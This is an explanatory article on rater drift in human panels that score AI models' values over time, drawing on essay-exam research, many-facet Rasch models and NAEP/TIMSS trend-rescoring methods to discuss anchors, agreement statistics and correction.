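# Human rater drift in long-running evaluations of AI model values

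## What it takes for a human panel to be a fixed reference

Rater drift is a systematic change over time in the scores that people give to work of the same quality. Researchers in educational testing have used the term since at least 2001, when Hoskens and Wilson, in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, applied it to examiners marking an essay. They meant variation over time in the raters' severity, where a more severe rater gives worse scores to the same item. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) point out in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that if examiners mark differently on two occasions, the estimate of how much the work has changed can be biased.

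People who evaluate AI run into the same problem. They often ask a panel, the group of people whose ratings serve as the reference, whether a model's answers are honest, harmless or morally sound. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), for instance, participants compared the responses that six large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) and a group of non-philosophers gave to short moral dilemmas.

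Suppose a panel of a hundred people scores one model's answers to a set of moral and safety questions from 1 to 10, and the mean is 7.0. A year later, the panel scores a newer model's answers to the same questions, and the mean is 7.4. The higher mean alone doesn't show that the newer model has better values, because the panel's standards may have changed.

A higher score may also mean that the same raters became milder over the year, or that panel turnover, the replacement of some or all members between rounds, swapped strict raters for lenient ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, distinguish these two explanations by whether the same person scores the same answer differently the second time, which happens if the raters themselves change but not if only the pool does. They note that earlier research on online product reviews attributed falling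 ratings to changes in the pool, since early buyers tend to like a product more than later ones do.

### One score, two unknowns

A simple equation covers all three explanations:

observed mean = answer quality − panel severity + random error

Panel severity here is the average of the members' severities, weighted by how many ratings each person contributes. It changes when members adjust their standards or when the membership changes.

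Even without random error, a rise of 0.4 has several possible explanations. The model may have improved by 0.4 while the panel stayed the same, the model may not have improved while the panel became 0.4 milder, or the model may have improved by 0.8 while the panel became 0.4 harsher. The evaluator has one number and two unknowns, the change in the model and the change in the panel, and collecting more ratings of the same kind does not help separate them.

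In *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), the arrival of a stricter reviewer hid most of an AI agent's improvement. The agent conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1, and human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked on every batch. A second joined in late May, took about half of each batch from then on, and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. From 9 May to 10 August, the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations. After adjusting for how severe each reviewer was, the improvement was 0.48.

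Zhang and Esposito could work this out because the two reviewers overlapped. If the second had replaced the first without any overlap, nobody could have told whether a change in the ratings came from the reviewer or the agent. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) likewise require some raters to score the same items when using the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that estimates item quality and rater severity on one scale.

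Overlap can reveal differences between raters, but not a change that all of them share. Zhang and Esposito concede that if both of micro1's reviewers had slowly become milder together, the result would look exactly like an improvement in the agent.

### Correcting with anchors

To detect the shared change, the panel can rate the same unchanged items, called anchors, in each round. A change in an anchor's score then shows a change in the raters. In the example, the evaluator could keep fifty old answers on file and mix them, unlabelled, into each year's batch. Stored answers are better anchors than new answers from a live model, because a provider can update a model without changing its name.

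| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 7.0 | 7.4 | +0.4 |
| Anchor answers | 6.0 | 5.6 | −0.4 |

The anchors did not get worse, so the panel became 0.4 points harsher. The newer model still gained 0.4 points, so its corrected gain is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 points.

Li (2026) explains the logic for AI judges, language models that score the output of other systems, in *Who Drifted*. The judge rescores a fixed set of items at regular intervals. Changes in the product under test can't affect those items, so their scores can change only if the judge does.

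The correction assumes that raters drift equally on the anchors and on the new answers. Suppose the old answers are full of stiff disclaimers, and over the year the panel has lost patience with disclaimers. The anchors' scores drop by 0.4, but the newer model doesn't write that way, so its score is unaffected. Its true gain is then 0.4, and the correction doubles it. If the panel has instead become 0.8 points harsher on the new answers and only 0.4 on the anchors, the true gain is 1.2 and the correction understates it.

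In micro1's data, the gap between the two reviewers varied by question. The second reviewer scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than the first on latency (how long the agent pauses) but only 0.13 lower on conversation structure, and flagged critical failures in 2.0% of recordings, compared with the first reviewer's 5.0%. Zhang and Esposito found that the gap was concentrated where the form asked for a judgement of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and was close to zero where it asked whether an event had happened. These are differences between two people, not changes within one, but if severity can vary this much by question, drift presumably can too. Most questions about whether an answer is kind or candid enough are questions of degree. The anchors therefore need to resemble the new answers in whatever respects the raters might be changing their minds about, and choosing and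 maintaining such anchors takes substantial work.

Anchors also add noise. If each of the four means in the table has an independent standard error of 0.1, the uncorrected gain has a standard error of about 0.14 and the corrected gain has one of 0.20. For a gain of 0.8, removing the bias is worth the lost precision.

### Inconsistent raters and drifting raters

People often contradict their own earlier labels, and most of that is not drift. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 crowdworkers label 50 texts in each of four language tasks, including spotting offensive language, and then repeat the work two weeks later. Intra-rater agreement, the rate at which a person gives the same item the same label both times, averaged 74%. The texts were hard, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them.

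If as many labels flip from "offensive" to "fine" as flip back, the overall rate doesn't change. This inconsistency is random, and averaging over more raters reduces it. When one rater's scores vary by about one point, the mean of 100 independent raters varies by about a tenth of a point, and the mean of 10,000 by about a hundredth. Adding raters doesn't reduce drift. A panel that has become 0.4 points harsher is that much harsher whether it has 100 members or 10,000. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, makes the same distinction between random error, which averages out, and systematic error, which doesn't.

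It takes many repeats to tell drift from random inconsistency. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, had two annotators label passages as annoying or not, with 80 hidden repeats each. On the repeats, one annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to "not annoying", so the changes were nearly balanced. The other changed two to "annoying" and none the other way. Two changes are too few to establish drift, yet this annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on passages from 2026 had risen from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next. Even if every repeated passage had been labelled once in each batch, a rise of that size would have produced a net change of only three or four labels in 80.

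### What agreement statistics can miss

Evaluators usually defend a panel's reliability by reporting an agreement statistic. The following example shows how drift affects each of the three common statistics. One rater scores the same five answers in two different years and accepts any answer that scores 6 or more.

| Answer | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, unacceptable | 3, unacceptable |
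| B | 5, unacceptable | 4, unacceptable |
| C | 6, acceptable | 5, unacceptable |
| D | 7, acceptable | 6, acceptable |
| E | 8, acceptable | 7, acceptable |

Percentage agreement is the share of items that received the same label both times. It is 80% (four out of five) for the verdicts and zero for the exact scores.

Cohen's kappa corrects the percentage for matches that would occur even if the rater had assigned labels at random. The formula is κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The rater accepted 60% of the answers in year 1 and 40% in year 2, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about 0.62. The correction matters most when nearly everything gets the same score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish looked at pairs of people who rated the factual accuracy of AI-written summaries from 1 to 7. The pairs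 gave identical scores 68.5% of the time, but a great many of the scores were 7s, and weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.50.

The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. It measures the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between items. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* describes the underlying model, in which each rating is an overall mean plus an item effect, a rater effect and some error. In the example, the two years stand in for two raters. The consistency version leaves the rater effect out of the total variance, and it equals 1.0 here because the five answers keep their order and spacing exactly. The absolute agreement version includes the rater effect. The variance is 2.5 between answers and 0.5 between years, so absolute agreement is 2.5 / 3.0, or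 0.83. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, take higher consistency than absolute agreement as a sign of systematic bias.

Which measure of agreement to use depends on the purpose. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* describes two raters who rank faces in the same order of attractiveness, though one always gives higher marks. That difference doesn't matter for picking out the top and bottom faces, but it does matter for applying a fixed cut-off or comparing this year's mean with last year's.

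Swapping the two columns would make the rater milder instead of harsher, but it would not change any of these figures. An evaluator looking for drift therefore also needs the average signed difference, which here is minus one point.

Evaluators mostly compute agreement between raters within a single round, so they can miss drift that the whole panel shares. If every rater scores one point lower in year 2 than in year 1, the intraclass correlation between them does not change. Abercrombie and colleagues expect it to be rare for raters to agree with each other while disagreeing with their own earlier labels. They suggest it could result from mass errors or from a shift in a whole population's values, and they cite the #MeToo and Black Lives Matter movements as examples of such a shift.

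### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

All the scores so far have been absolute ratings, in which a rater judges one item against a standard held in mind and gives a verdict such as 7 out of 10 or "unacceptable". In a comparative judgement, the rater sees two items together and chooses the better one. Psychologists have distinguished the two since Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s, and drift should affect them differently.

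Chen and colleagues show why with a model of a voter who sees two answers and has a private threshold for what is acceptable. The voter rejects both answers if the better one falls below the threshold, and otherwise picks whichever seems better. If the answers are worth 6 and 7 and the threshold rises from 5 to 8, the voter goes from accepting the 7 to rejecting both, but still ranks the 7 above the 6 because the threshold doesn't affect which answer seems better. Chen and colleagues found roughly this pattern in public votes on unchanged chatbots, where "both are bad" verdicts rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month and the ranking showed no trend in 2024.

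An evaluator could show this year's panel last year's answers alongside this year's and ask which are better. The panel's overall strictness cancels out because it applies equally to both sets. But a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable, so a model can win every comparison and still be unacceptable.

Comparisons between answers stay the same when only a rater's threshold shifts, but they can reverse when the rater's priorities change. Suppose one answer scores 8 for honesty and 4 for kindness, and another scores 5 and 8. A rater who weighs the two equally prefers the second answer, 6.5 to 6. If the same rater later gives honesty 70% of the weight, the first answer wins, 6.8 to 5.9.

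### No answer key

An evaluator who doubts a panel's judgements on factual questions can look up the correct answers, but this is rarely possible with moral questions. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) describe the usual reasoning that, without a ground truth about which response is morally appropriate, human judgement is the best available proxy. They argue that using an AI judge doesn't avoid this problem, because one would first have to know that the judge has the moral sensitivity being tested.

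Their own workaround is to test for stability instead of quality. They add morally irrelevant detail to a case and check whether the model still picks out the same morally relevant features, so no person has to rate the answers. But the method assumes that models do well on the plain version of a case, and the evidence for that comes from earlier comparisons with people.

Anchors have the same limitation. Li checks the AI judge against human labels and admits that the check weakens if the standard behind those labels shifts. A human panel has no further set of labels to be checked against. Anchors can show that the panel's standard has moved, but not whether it was right before or is right now, and sometimes the newer standard is better. For example, a panel that has learned to notice condescension towards disabled people will mark down old answers that it used to let through. That is rater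 drift by definition, though few people would want to undo it.

In the worked example, the gain is 0.8 by either year's standard as long as the drift is uniform, but the level depends on which standard is used. If the evaluator requires a score of 7.5 before release, the newer model passes by the first year's standard, with 7.8, and fails by the second year's, with 7.4. Someone has to decide which panel to trust, because the scores alone don't show which is right.

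## Essay examiners who become harsher or milder

At exam boards, senior examiners agree on the right scores for a set of sample papers before scoring starts. A rater who departs from those scores is wrong by definition, so researchers can measure drift from a fixed point. They have done this with essay examiners for decades.

### What can change in an examiner

Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, named three pairs of changes in how raters score. Primacy and recency are changes in severity that favour the essays read early and late respectively. Centrality and extremism are changes in how much of the scale the rater uses. An examiner who gives plenty of 1s and 6s on Monday but almost only 3s and 4s by Friday has drifted towards the centre, perhaps without any change in the average score. Practice and fatigue are changes in accuracy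 as a rater gets better at the job or tires of it.

Centrality, the tendency to score toward the middle of the scale, can mislead an evaluator who counts failures, even if the mean score stays the same. If a panel slowly stops using the bottom score, the share of answers rated "unacceptable" falls even though the answers are no better.

Wolfe and colleagues tested their detection methods on simulated ratings, where they knew which raters were drifting. The methods detected changes in severity and in use of the scale, at least when the drift was moderate or large. They were much worse at detecting practice and fatigue, where the chance of detection passed 50% only for very large effects. Real examiners can become tired and harsh at the same time, but each simulation contained only one pattern of drift, a criticism by later researchers that Park (2011) relays in *Rater Drift in Constructed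 Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*.

### Putting severity into an equation

The standard tool for this work is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. For two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k, it can be written as

ln(P(k) / P(k−1)) = θ − β(item) − β(rater) − d(k)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that the rater gives the higher score of the two. Its unit is the logit. Zero logits means an even chance, and one logit means about 73%. On the right-hand side:

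- θ is the ability of the person who wrote the essay. In an evaluation of AI, it would be the quality of the model.
- β(item) is the difficulty of the question.
- β(rater) is the rater's severity.
- d(k) is the difficulty of the step up to score k. Raters may hand out 5s freely and 6s hardly ever, in which case the last step is a steep one.

All the parameters are on one scale, so a rater who is half a logit harsher lowers a score as much as a question that is half a logit harder. This version cannot represent drift, because β(rater), the rater's harshness, is a single number for the whole job.

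Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, sets out three ways of adding time. The simplest subtracts one more term, β(time), which is the average severity of all the raters in a given hour, day or session:

ln(P(k) / P(k−1)) = θ − β(item) − β(rater) − β(time) − d(k)

This version picks up a shift in the whole group but can't show which raters changed. Another version gives each rater a separate severity for each period, β(rater, time). Hoskens and Wilson used a version that gives each rater a separate severity for each question in each period, so an examiner can get harsher on one question and not on another.

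Suppose an essay has an even chance of getting the higher of two scores, so the right-hand side is zero. If the rater becomes 0.3 logits more severe, the right-hand side falls to −0.3, and the chance of the higher score falls to e^(−0.3) / (1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 43%. The same change has a smaller effect near the ends of the scale, where a 90% chance would fall only to 87%.

When a question has more than two possible scores, the effects add up over the steps. For example, an essay exactly in the middle might be scored from 0 to 2 on a question whose first step is one logit easier than average and whose second step is one logit harder.

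| Score | Original severity | 0.3 logits harsher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 28% |
| 1 | 58% | 57% |
| 2 | 21% | 15% |
| Mean score | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The share of middle scores barely changes, but the mean drops by 0.13. (Uto multiplies the right-hand side by a constant, 1.7, as many authors do. On that scale a rise of 0.3 would cut the even chance to 37.5%, so severities from different papers are not always in the same unit.)

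Each added severity term has to be estimated from the same scores. To compensate, Uto assumes that a rater's severity in one period is close to their severity in the previous period, and estimates separately how much each rater's severity tends to change. In simulated exams with 100 to 500 essays, this cut the typical error in a rater's severity from 0.24 to 0.17 when every rater scored every essay, and from 0.40 to 0.28 when only two raters scored each essay. The reduced errors are about 0.28 and 0.47 in ordinary logits, after multiplying by 1.7. So even in the best of these designs, the typical error is about as large as a 0.3-logit change in one examiner's severity, though a larger exam would reduce it.

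The equation also can't separate a rater's severity from the quality of the essays unless the scoring is designed to allow it. Uto had ten raters score 134 essays over four days, a quarter each day, and shuffled the order for each rater. If a rater's scores dropped on the third day, it was unlikely to be because the essays were weaker. A yearly evaluation of AI models has no such shuffle, because the old model's answers arrive one year and the new model's the next, so it still needs anchors.

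### When the last essay affects the next

All of these versions treat the scores within a period as if the order didn't matter. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, drop that assumption. In their model, a rater's severity towards the current item depends partly on the quality of the item just before it:

average extra severity = ρ × quality of the previous item

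Each rater has a separate ρ, which is positive if the rater scores more harshly after a good essay and negative if the rater scores more leniently after one. Research on essays has found both patterns. Park describes a 1984 experiment by Hughes and Keeling in which essays got higher scores after a poor one, and neither scoring instructions nor model essays removed the effect. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017) instead reports assimilation, where a score is pulled towards the one before it.

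Mignemi and colleagues also let discrimination, or how sharply raters tell good items from bad, vary with an item's position in the sequence. They tested the model on 100 participants from a larger study in which people each smelled ten odours at home, combining the ratings of how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible each odour was. Discrimination rose from 0.86 for the first odour, peaked at about 1.10 around the eighth and ninth, then fell to 1.05. This looks like the effect of practice, perhaps followed by a little fatigue.

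The evidence that severity depended on the previous odour was weaker. Some raters had an estimated ρ above 1 in absolute value, which would be a very large effect, but the uncertainty intervals included zero. The two order effects together improved a standard measure of predictive fit by about 14 points, after refinements unrelated to order had improved it by about 1,500. Each person gave only ten ratings, which is little data for estimating a personal habit, and lay people smelling chemicals at home are very different from examiners using a rubric.

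If the effect exists in panels that judge AI, it would hide some of a new model's improvement. Suppose the new model's answers are one logit better than the old model's and ρ is 0.2 for every rater. Each new answer follows an answer that is one logit better on average, so raters are 0.2 logits harsher and the gain looks like 0.8. Shuffling anchors in among the new answers would correct this, because raters would judge the anchors with the same extra harshness. Rating the anchors in a separate sitting would not, because each anchor would follow another anchor instead of a new answer.

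Changes in discrimination are harder to repair than changes in severity. An analyst can subtract a known amount of harshness, but can't recover from a rater's scores a difference between two essays that the rater no longer notices. In Park's simulations, changes in severity had only a minimal effect on how accurately a statistical model sorted essays into score categories, while changes in discrimination had a larger effect.

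### Four studies of real examiners

Hoskens and Wilson gave raters feedback during scoring of the Golden State Examination, a Californian test for high-school students. They estimated each rater's severity in five successive periods. Table leaders interpreted the results and reported to the raters. Park summarises an earlier attempt by Wilson and Case, which supplied feedback on half-day intervals. Significant drift remained, and the feedback helped some raters more than others.

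In the Golden State study, the raters drifted towards the mean, so the harsh ones became milder and the mild ones harsher. One would hope feedback has this effect, but the planned comparison with a control condition failed. Hoskens and Wilson suspected that the table leaders had contaminated the control condition, perhaps by carrying over what they had learned. Some convergence would have appeared anyway, because a rater who looks exceptionally harsh in one short period does so partly by chance and will probably look more ordinary in the next.

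Even when it works, this kind of feedback only brings raters closer to their colleagues. To keep the whole group from becoming harsher or milder, the feedback has to be based on something outside the group.

The Advanced Placement (AP) exam in English literature, which American high-school students take for college credit, posed a more basic problem because each essay got only one rating, so readers had no essays in common. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007) describe a way around this in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*. Highly experienced readers chose benchmark essays and agreed on a score for each, and ordinary readers received copies during live scoring, which linked readers through shared essays. The researchers also recorded when each reader started and finished every packet.

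Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, looked for drift in the ratings from the 2002 exam. Some readers' accuracy changed significantly as the scoring went on, and others changed how they used the score categories. So individual trained readers do drift within a single scoring session, but the study doesn't show that the average moved. A study by Congdon and McQueen in Park's review has the same limit. In it, 16 raters scored the work of 8,285 primary-school pupils over seven days, and individual raters' severity differed significantly from day to day.

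Palermo, Bunch and Ridge studied average drift over years instead of days. They compared three yearly administrations, from 2016 to 2018, of a test used in several American states, using expert-scored papers as a fixed reference. According to *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), a summary by their employer, Measurement Incorporated, the scoring of mathematics was fairly stable. Raters became slightly harsher on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately milder on others. The cumulative drift in pupils' final results was less than one point on scales that were 432 to 582 points wide.

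That is tiny, the same fraction of the range as about 0.02 points on a panel's scale from 1 to 10. But the figure is for a whole test, and drifts in opposite directions can cancel in a total. If an evaluator publishes separate scores for honesty, kindness and caution, the drift in each would show in full. For that evaluator, the finding of "moderately increasing leniency" on one essay trait might be more relevant.

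Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, had much more data over a shorter period. It covers the spring 2017 scoring of an English test that about 1.7 million pupils took. During normal scoring, 1,329 raters gave 644,670 scores to 15,087 responses that experts had already scored. The responses were short answers worth 0 to 2 points; Palermo excluded full essays. On the first day, raters were on average 0.16 points away from the expert score, and this did not change meaningfully afterwards. Individual raters' accuracy varied considerably from day to day and from response to response. Stable differences between raters accounted for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between responses accounted for 22%.

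Palermo measured accuracy as the absolute difference from the expert score, which doesn't show whether a rater is too harsh or too mild. If the raters had all started out slightly too generous and finished equally too strict, their accuracy would have looked constant. The difference of 0.16 limits such a swing to about a third of a point at most. A swing that large is unlikely, but it wouldn't be small on a scale from 0 to 2. The 2019 study is the better evidence on severity because it recorded the direction of the differences.

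### Why the average holds, and whether a values panel could copy it

Part of the explanation is that averaging over more raters reduces the effect of individual drift, though not of drift that all raters share. If each rater independently drifts by typically 0.3 logits, the average drifts by less than 0.01 logits for 1,329 raters and nearly 0.1 for ten.

Palermo attributes the small differences between raters and teams to the scoring procedure, which probably also helps explain why the raters didn't all drift in the same direction. Applicants needed a four-year degree, references and an interview. They studied the rubric and sample responses for each score, then practised with feedback. To qualify, they had to match the expert score on at least seven out of ten responses in a set. They had two sets to try, and a single score that was off by two points failed a set.

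After that, one response in twenty was an expert-scored check paper that looked like any other, and a second rater independently scored 15% of all responses. When a rater's results were poor, supervisors reread that rater's work. Raters could also send a puzzling response to their team leader instead of guessing. A rater whose standard was slipping therefore had a good chance of hearing about it within days. This doesn't prove that the procedure prevented drift, because there was no comparable group of untrained raters.

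An evaluator of AI could copy much of this. Hidden repeats, double ratings and supervisors cost money but raise no problem in principle, whereas expert scores do. Suppose a group of ethicists agrees that a chatbot's reply to a question about euthanasia deserves a 3, and the evaluator uses such scores to qualify and correct raters. Applicants who would have given the reply an 8 are rejected, and those who would have given it a 5 learn to give it a 3. This is the intended result in essay marking, because the score is supposed to mean what the rubric says. But if the evaluation is meant to find out what people think of a model's values, the qualifying test excludes some of the people the evaluation was meant to ask.

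The exam method would suit a company that wants to know whether its model follows a written policy. Much like an exam board, the company can train its raters to apply the policy as written. It would then get steady scores for compliance, which are useful but don't measure whether the answers are morally sound.

The amount of room a task leaves for a personal standard also matters. Giving a short answer 0, 1 or 2 points leaves little. Essays leave more, and Palermo, Bunch and Ridge found moderate drift in essay scoring. Judging whether a reply is manipulative or merely persuasive presumably leaves more still, so raters of AI values will probably drift more than exam raters do.

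Palermo's check scores came on average about 16 days after a rater's first, and little happens in 16 days that would change every rater's view of what makes a good paragraph. Members of a values panel that runs for three years will all see the same news and the same new chatbots, which could shift their standards in the same direction. The panel will also lose members. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that individual raters' characteristics were not stable from one administration to the next. The group's characteristics became steadier when the same people stayed on, and less steady again when many newcomers joined.

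An evaluator also cannot measure a panel's severity once and use that estimate to correct all later ratings. Park describes a study in which Harik and colleagues adjusted scores on a clinical skills exam using earlier estimates of each rater's severity. The adjustment worked when the estimates were one or two months old, but after five or six months it was ineffective and could make the scores worse. Some national testing programs have current raters rescore papers from earlier years, which gives a new estimate each time. Harik's results suggest that correcting a panel's July ratings with a severity estimate from January might be worse than not correcting them.

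## National tests that rescore old papers to hold a standard

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils and reports whether they are doing better or worse than in earlier years. Pupils answer many questions in their own words, so people have to score the answers, and these raters change from year to year. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs NAEP, reports that 327 people scored reading in 2019 and 231 in 2022, so at least 96 of the first group did not return. TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science in the fourth and eighth grades, has the same turnover in dozens of countries. Both programmes use trend rescoring, in which current raters score a sample of an earlier year's papers to check whether the standard has changed.

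### How trend rescoring works

NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process* (2005) describes how staff settle the scoring guide and training papers in a question's first year, and scorers then use them for as long as the question is in service. That year, a second scorer also independently scores some of the answers, about 500 out of 2,000 in a small assessment. The rate at which the two scorers agree gives later years a baseline.

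At the next assessment, new scorers must match the old scores on a set of old papers before they can start on new ones. They get more old papers throughout the job and must keep meeting this requirement to continue. They see one answer at a time on a screen. TIMSS does much the same, according to *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024). Each country gets back 200 of its own earlier answers per question, and the software divides them among everyone who scores that question.

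For questions with two or three score levels, NCES says that exact agreement between the old and new scores should be within 8 percentage points of the earlier year's baseline, and Cohen's kappa should be above 0.7. For questions with four to six levels, the limits are 10 points and 0.6.

Those limits alone would let a lot of drift through. Suppose a question is worth 0 or 1, half the old answers got a 1, and first-year scorers agreed with each other 95% of the time. The new scorers pass with 87%. If every changed score went from 1 to 0, the share of correct answers would fall by 13 percentage points, and kappa would still be 0.74. So NAEP also checks the mean. The formula in NCES's *t statistics*, a page last updated in 2009, amounts to

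t = mean change in score / (standard deviation of the changes / √number of papers)

If t fell outside the range −1.5 to 1.5, the scorers stopped work until a trainer and a supervisor had decided on a response, usually discussing answers or retraining. The limit is strict enough that NCES puts the rate of false alarms at about 15% when there are many papers.

Whether a given drift stops scoring depends on the number of papers rescored. Suppose scores drop by 0.05 on average and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.6. With 600 papers, t is about −2.0 and scoring stops, but with 200, t is about −1.2 and scoring continues.

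A programme can adjust the scores instead of retraining raters. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes an adjustment based on the difference between the two groups' averages. Donoghue and Sgammato note that if neither remedy is good enough, a programme may have to treat the question as a different one in each year or drop it.

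Retraining a panel that judges AI values has the same drawback as an exam board's qualifying test, because it replaces the new members' opinions with the old ones. Adjusting the reported number instead leaves their opinions unchanged. It also makes the measurement more trustworthy, because NAEP's scorers have practised on old papers, and their agreement with the old scores partly reflects that practice.

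### How well the scores hold

*Reviewing the TIMSS Achievement Data* (Tyack, Fishbein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scores from 2019 and 2023 agreed exactly on 88% to 96% of answers, averaged across countries, depending on the subject and grade. Two scorers working in the same country in 2023 agreed on 94% to 97%. Four years and a change of staff therefore seem to have lowered agreement by a few percentage points at most, although the comparison is rough because the 2019–2023 range covers only 19 of the questions that people scored, and the range for 2023 alone covers all of them.

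Agreement rates don't show whether the changed scores went up or down, so these figures alone can't rule out drift. The answers are also worth only one or two points, which makes agreement easier. NCES would accept 60% agreement on a complex piece of writing with six score levels.

TIMSS has also reduced drift by having computers score more of the questions, about 80% in 2023. For some drawings, software compares the pupil's image with a correct one, pixel by pixel, and applies the same rule in every country and every cycle. Evaluators can't use this method to judge whether a chatbot refused a request tactfully, because they have no single correct answer to compare its reply with.

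### Which old papers to rescore

A random sample of old papers may contain too few with the top score to show whether scorers are applying that score correctly. Programmes therefore often pick extra papers from the rarer score levels, or an equal number from every level. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) showed that sampling this way can badly distort both the agreement rate and the t statistic.

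This example starts from figures in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023). On a question worth 0 or 1, 80% of first-year answers got a 1. A second scorer from the same year would confirm 90% of the 1s but only 60% of the 0s, because many of the 0s were borderline answers that the first scorer happened to read strictly. Suppose later scorers either keep this standard or become harsher and lower 25% of the 1s while raising only 25% of the 0s.

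| Sample of 200 old papers | Later scorers | 1s lowered | 0s raised | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 ones, 40 zeros (as in year 1) | Same standard | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 100 ones, 100 zeros | Same standard | 10 | 40 | +0.15 |
| 160 ones, 40 zeros (as in year 1) | Harsher | 40 | 10 | −0.15 |
| 100 ones, 100 zeros | Harsher | 25 | 25 | 0 |

With equal numbers of 1s and 0s, scorers who haven't changed look much too lenient. Their t is about 4.4, so a supervisor would stop the work and teach them to be stricter, which would create real drift. The harsher scorers would pass the check on the mean. Kappa also depends on the mix of papers. In the examples from McClellan and colleagues, changing only the mix moves it from 0.50 to 0.41 or 0.525.

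Reweighting corrects the averages by counting each paper in proportion to how common its score was in the first year. In the sample of 100 ones and 100 zeros, each 1 counts as 1.6 papers and each 0 as 0.4. The unchanged scorers then lower 10 × 1.6 = 16 scores and raise 40 × 0.4 = 16, so the false drift disappears. Their agreement rate also rises from 75% to the correct 84%.

Reweighting doesn't fully fix the significance test. Donoghue and colleagues warn that the reweighted statistics have the right expected value but may not follow the usual sampling distributions. The number of 1s and 0s in the sample was chosen rather than left to chance, and the ordinary formula ignores this. In the example, the formula gives a standard error of 0.028 for the mean change, when the correct value is 0.026. The discrepancy is small here but could be larger in other samples.

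Donoghue and Sgammato test a different solution, which compares papers that first got the same score. They take all the papers that first got a 0 and check whether later scorers raise more of them than second scorers did in the first year. They repeat this for each score and combine the results. In their simulations, the false alarm rate stayed at about 2% however they chose the papers, and the best version detected 79% of real changes on average. But the smallest change in severity they simulated was half a standard deviation of answer quality, and AI evaluators would often want to detect smaller ones. The method also needs double scores from the first year, which nobody can collect afterwards.

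The same problem arises if someone evaluating an AI model picks the worst-rated answers from year 1 as anchors. Some were rated worst partly by bad luck, so their scores will tend to rise in year 2 even if the panel hasn't changed. The effect is small with a hundred ratings per answer but can be large with one or two. The evaluator can avoid it by using one set of year 1 ratings to choose the anchors and a second, independent set as the baseline.

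### How many anchors, and how long they last

TIMSS rescores 200 old papers per question, and NAEP has used more. NCES's *Range of response codes, percentage exact agreement, and Cohen's Kappa* lists 600 earlier answers that scorers rescored in 2004 for one reading question. But rescoring more answers to the same question helps only up to a point, because raters may drift on one question and not on another. If drift varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, anchors from three questions leave an error of about 0.29 points in the average drift, however many answers each question has. Anchors from fifty questions reduce that error to about 0.07 points. A values panel should therefore rescore a few answers to each of many questions.

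The anchors also have to cover the range of scores that the new answers will get. McClellan and colleagues point out that if pupils improve, more of them get the top score, which is the score the old papers offer the least evidence about. AI models improve quickly, so a random set of first-year answers might contain almost none as good as those the panel will rate three years later. The evaluator should oversample the best early answers, reweight the results to correct for this, and add some answers from each new generation of models.

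Raters shouldn't be able to tell which items are anchors. This is fairly easy with schoolwork, since a child's explanation of evaporation looks much the same in 2019 as in 2023. An old chatbot answer may be recognizable as old because it mentions a training cut-off or an obsolete product. Panel members may also remember it. The average NAEP reading scorer in 2022 scored about 6,500 answers and so had little chance of recalling one from years before, but a panel member who rates a hundred answers a year may well remember a striking one. Seeing the same wrongdoing repeatedly may also make it seem less wrong. A large store of anchors helps, because no member then needs to see the same anchor twice.

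Anchors can also stop being comparable. NAEP has no cross-year figures for writing in 2011, because pupils took the test on computers for the first time and NCES started a new scale. When NAEP changed the procedures for its long-term trend assessment in 2004, it kept the trend line by collecting data under the old and new procedures in parallel, according to the National Assessment Governing Board, which sets NAEP's policy. An evaluator who wants to change the rating scale or the instructions could do the same for one round, with half the panel using each version.

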